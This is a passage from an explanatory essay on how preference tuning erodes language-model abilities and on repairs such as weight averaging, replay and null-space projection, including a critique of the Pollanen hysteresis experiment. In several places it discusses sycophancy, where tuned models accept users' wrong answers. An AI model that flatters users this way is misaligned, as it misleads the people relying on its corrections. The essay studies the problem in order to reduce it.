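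They then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text, on facts it had already learned. When they trained it on fictitious people with randomly chosen details, its accuracy on the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers instead, its accuracy never recovered. The kind of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful and training did not reduce it.

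But most of those facts weren't lost either. Palit and colleagues removed the largest component of the change in each of the model's weight matrices. This restored most of the old facts in both experiments, whereas removing a random component of the same size did nothing. The repair also lowered recall of the new facts, but when the repaired and unrepaired models were equally accurate on those, the repaired model recalled more of the old ones.

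Tuning for agreeableness may resemble the experiment with products more than the one with fictitious people. A warm manner raises the reward on almost every prompt, so a shift towards it would stay useful throughout training. That shift could keep the model from giving other answers for as long as the tuning lasted, even if the model had lost little. This is only a guess, because the experiments tested factual recall in small models trained on text rather than on people's preferences.

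### Averaging the weights before and after tuning

The best-studied repair combines the tuned model with a saved copy from before tuning. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, made the first systematic comparison of this method with others. For every weight, they calculated

averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before RLHF + α × weight after RLHF

where α (alpha) is between 0 and 1. If a weight was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.60 after, an α of 0.2 gives 0.52. The calculation needs no further training. Their "before" model had already gone through instruction tuning, so averaging could undo only losses from the preference stage.

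Lin and colleagues mainly used OpenLLaMA-3B, which they tuned on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. As the reward rose during RLHF, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Every method of limiting these losses also lowered the reward somewhat, so they tested each method at several strengths and plotted its reward against its test scores as a curve. A method is better if its curve shows higher test scores at the same reward.

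Weight averaging had a better curve than nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, and training only a small set of added weights. It also did better than increasing the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Lin and colleagues explain this with a simplified theory in which each model relies on many features of the text, any of which can mislead it. Two models that rely on different features are less likely to both be misled, so combining them helps if both tasks can use the same kinds of features. Combining them doesn't help if the tasks have nothing in common, because one model's features are then no use for the other's task, or if both models already rely on identical features.

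The theory also suggests why layers should have different weights in the average. Early layers tend to represent basic properties of words, which are useful both for translation and for pleasing a rater. Later layers are more specialised. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging the first eight layers improved both the reward and the test scores, while averaging the other blocks gave different trade-offs.

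They then let each block have its own α. To choose the three values, they collected high-reward answers from the tuned model and looked for the combination that made those answers most likely, while keeping the average α fixed. This improved the trade-off curve further and didn't require any examples of the abilities they wanted to protect. Six or nine blocks worked slightly less well than three, probably because the method began to fit the chosen answers too closely.

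This version of averaging raised the scores of Zephyr 7B, a model tuned with DPO, from 37.5 to 38.9 in reading comprehension and from 36.6 to 37.2 in translation. The model's win rate against GPT-4 in a test of helpfulness also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, and without the model's scores from before DPO, it's unclear how much of the loss averaging recovered. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate the loss.

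They report that their recommended α of 0.2 reduces the tax without lowering the reward, but according to the formula, it keeps only a fifth of what RLHF changed. It would be surprising if so little were enough, so 0.2 may be the weight on the model from before RLHF.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, later averaged base models with finished assistants, which covers all stages of tuning together. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, tuning had lowered the accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 42.4% to 39.8% and raised its calibration error from 0.02 to 0.53. The best average of the two models was much better calibrated than the tuned model and more than 4 points more accurate, which made it at least as accurate as the base model.

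Results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were similar. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the base model scored 31.5% and the tuned model 29.1%. A model made by averaging their weights, with the tuned model counting for 70%, scored 33.0%. Its calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. Averaged models can also give more varied answers than tuned ones, and one predicted the spread of people's answers better than either of the models it came from.

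Hu and colleagues tested many weighted averages of the base and tuned models and reported the best one for each test, so developers should expect a smaller gain in accuracy than the one reported. An equal mix of the two models still worked reasonably well across tests, and the benefit grew with model size. Averages closer to the base model were worse at following instructions and more likely to produce toxic text. The method requires access to both models' weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

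Neither study measured sycophancy, so it isn't clear whether averaging would make a model more willing to disagree. Recovery through averaging also doesn't show that the tuned model still had the ability. The saved copy supplies half or more of the weights in some of these averages, so the ability may have come from that copy.

### Mixing in earlier data

Preventing a loss may be easier than repairing it. One way to prevent it is replay, in which developers keep training the model on some of its earlier material while they tune it. OpenAI did this when it mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's tuning.

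Choosing which pretraining text to replay is difficult. Lin and colleagues tried replaying up to four times as much pretraining text as tuning data, but replay still did worse than weight averaging on translation and common-sense questions. It did better only on reading comprehension. Even the largest sample was a tiny fraction of the model's 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining text, so it probably contained few or no examples of some abilities. Most companies also don't publish their pretraining data.

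Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, propose RECAP, a method that adjusts the mixture of tasks during training. It shifts effort from tasks that have stopped improving to those where the model is doing badly or its results are unstable. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can weaken a model's perception and its faithfulness to what it has been shown. In tests on two models that handle images and text, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, RECAP preserved general abilities during this training and also improved reasoning.

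The method needs no extra models, so developers could easily add it to existing training. It would probably help with preference tuning too, but Phan and colleagues tested a different kind of training. It can protect only the abilities and behaviors that developers measure. If they replay examples of mathematics and translation but none in which a user is confidently wrong, nothing in the mixture will preserve the model's willingness to correct that user.

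Freezing part of the network avoids the need for old data. Zheng and colleagues found that early layers play an important role in spurious forgetting. Keeping those layers fixed raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while other methods that didn't store old data reached at most 22%. Before the new training, however, the model had answered nearly all of those questions correctly. Lin and colleagues also got their best results from restoring early layers, though the two studies used very different tasks.

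### Keeping updates away from existing skills

Another approach removes the part of each update that would interfere with other tasks. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied it to safety training. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, W. The researchers ran 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through a model and collected the inputs to each layer in a matrix K. They then allowed only changes Δ (delta) for which

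ΔK = 0, so that (W + Δ)K = WK

The layer then gives the same outputs as before for those examples, however much its outputs change for other inputs. Suppose a layer has two inputs and the general examples use only the first. If safety training would change the two weights by 3 and 4, the method changes them by 0 and 4.

Real examples use almost every direction at least slightly, so protecting every direction they use would leave no room for safety training. Niu and colleagues therefore protect only the directions that the examples use more than a set amount. The table compares their method with DPO on safety preferences. The figure for harmful answers is the share of harmful requests that succeeded in HarmBench, a standard safety test. GSM8K contains primary-school word problems, and MATH contains harder problems.

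| Model | Harmful answers | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before safety training | 7.5% | 75.4% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, safety DPO | 5.7% | 62.6% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, projection | 0.2% | 76.4% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before safety training | 13.8% | 81.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safety DPO | 18.3% | 80.7% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, projection | 0.5% | 82.0% | 75.1% |

Projection kept nearly all of the mathematical ability and made both models much safer. The comparison with DPO isn't quite fair, because Niu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which may suit the task better. A closer comparison used the same reinforcement learning with and without projection. Without projection or the usual penalty, training made the models safe but damaged their general abilities. The penalty protected those abilities but prevented much of the gain in safety, while projection largely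 preserved both the abilities and the gain in safety.

The method protects only the abilities that its examples cover. Increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples preserved more general ability but made the models less safe, because it left fewer directions for safety training to use. Even with projection, Llama 3's score on an instruction-following test fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses gradients instead of layer inputs to estimate which weight changes matter for general abilities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, then removes those directions from each safety update. The remaining update is at a right angle to the gradients for those abilities, so a very small step no longer affects the abilities.

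This also removes helpful side effects, so safety training that would have improved the model's mathematics leaves it unchanged. Larger training steps can still interfere, because the calculation holds only for small ones.

Neither method has been shown to work on agreeableness. Protecting ordinary mathematics problems would probably preserve a model's answers to them, but the inputs are different when a user includes a wrong answer with the problem, and tuning could still teach the model to accept the wrong answer. Developers would have to include conversations like these among the protected examples. They would also have to start from a model that handles them well, because projection preserves bad answers too.

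### An experiment with a lasting loss

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) makes the most direct claim that preference tuning can cause lasting damage. Pollanen tuned Mistral-7B with DPO on two schedules that both ended with β at 0.01. One copy trained for 200 steps at 0.01. The other trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then for 200 more at 0.01. Pollanen ran each schedule with five random seeds.

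Pollanen measured each ability with a few fixed questions, or probes, by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to a right answer and a wrong one. The score is the difference between their log probabilities per token, so a positive score means the model favours the right answer.

| Ability | Number of probes | β = 0.01 throughout | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 3 | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
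| Following a format | 4 | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | 2 | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

On the logic probes, the right answer was typically about 1.3 times as likely per token as the wrong one after direct training, but only 0.9 times as likely after the longer route. Pollanen calls this hysteresis, a physics term for when a system's state depends on its history as well as its current conditions.

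The second copy also trained for twice as long. Pollanen finds its worse scores more surprising for this reason, but longer preference tuning can cause losses, as it did in the small InstructGPT model. A third copy trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would have separated the effect of the higher setting from the effect of the extra training. Without it, the experiment can't show that the order of the settings mattered.

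The logic score also rests on only three questions. In Pollanen's main run at β = 0.01, the model scored −0.62 on one syllogism, +2.38 on another and −1.62 on a question about ordering. The average was +0.04, slightly positive even though the model preferred the wrong answer on two of the three questions. The average across the five direct runs of the later experiment was +0.29, so chance alone can move the score by much of the reported difference.

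The statistical evidence is borderline. The logic result has a p-value of 0.032 with a t-test but 0.0625 with a Wilcoxon test, which relies only on the ranks of the differences. With five pairs, a two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so it could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The t-test can reach that threshold, but none of the three results would remain significant after a standard correction for testing three abilities.

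Another problem is that Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure to satisfy preferences, whereas in the usual derivation of DPO, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. By that derivation, the second copy would have begun with the gentler setting. Pollanen's reading is partly justified in a short run, because each pair's initial push on the weights is proportional to β. But Pollanen used AdamW, a training algorithm that largely cancels out differences in the push's overall size. Measuring how far each copy had moved from the original model would have shown which setting was stronger in practice.

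Pollanen's other main result is that versions of Llama 2 7B with a higher preference margin tended to score lower on the logic questions. The margin measures how strongly a model favours preferred answers over rejected ones, and its correlation with the logic score was −0.91 across 13 values of β. Developers often use the margin to choose between versions of a model, so they could choose one that is worse at logic.

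A correlation measures how closely two measurements move together, but not how large the change is. Llama 2's logic score stayed negative at every setting, and Pollanen describes it as frozen, so the −0.91 may reflect small differences. In Mistral-7B, the correlation was +0.27. Mistral also did best on GSM8K's word problems with β at 0.02, the setting that supposedly damaged its logic. The results are a good reason to test abilities directly instead of relying on the margin, but they don't establish a general loss of reasoning.

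*Capability Traps in DPO*, which appears to be a later version of the same study, reports lasting losses in mathematics and formatting rather than logic. Formatting is the only ability for which both versions report a lasting loss.

Even if the damage is real, the experiment doesn't show that it is permanent. The second stage continued to train the model on preferences, only with a different β. Pollanen didn't test whether a prompt or training on logic problems could restore the lost logical ability. Such a test would distinguish a suppressed ability from an erased one.

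### Further training and feral recovery

Training a tuned model on other data can pull it back towards its behaviour before tuning. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They saved copies of several models at successive points in tuning, then trained later copies to imitate earlier ones and earlier copies to imitate later ones. Imitating the earlier copies was easier in every model and dataset they tested. The pull was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

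Ji and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data behind each kind of behaviour. In their theory, when new training disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If a model saw 1,000 times as much text in pretraining as in tuning, its fit to the tuning data would change 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same force. The theory relies on strong assumptions about the data, and they haven't tested it across a model's whole training.

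Elasticity, the pull back toward the base model's behavior, could help an ability return if tuning had only suppressed it. But the pull isn't selective, so a model might become both less flattering and less careful. Behaving more like a base model also doesn't guarantee better reasoning. Some kinds of tuning last better than others. In Anthropic's experiments, the benefits of teaching Claude about its constitution survived later reinforcement learning.

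Feral mink regained most of their relative brain size after facing new selection pressures in the wild. Ending preference tuning does not by itself reverse any losses in a model, because the model's weights stay fixed while people use it. Each conversation can change what is in the prompt, but the next one starts from the same weights.

To test whether the losses can be reversed, a developer could take a model tuned for agreeableness and reward it only for correct answers, including answers that contradict the user. None of these studies has done this. The developer would also need to give the same training to a copy that had never been tuned for agreeableness, to show how much of any improvement was recovery and how much was new learning.
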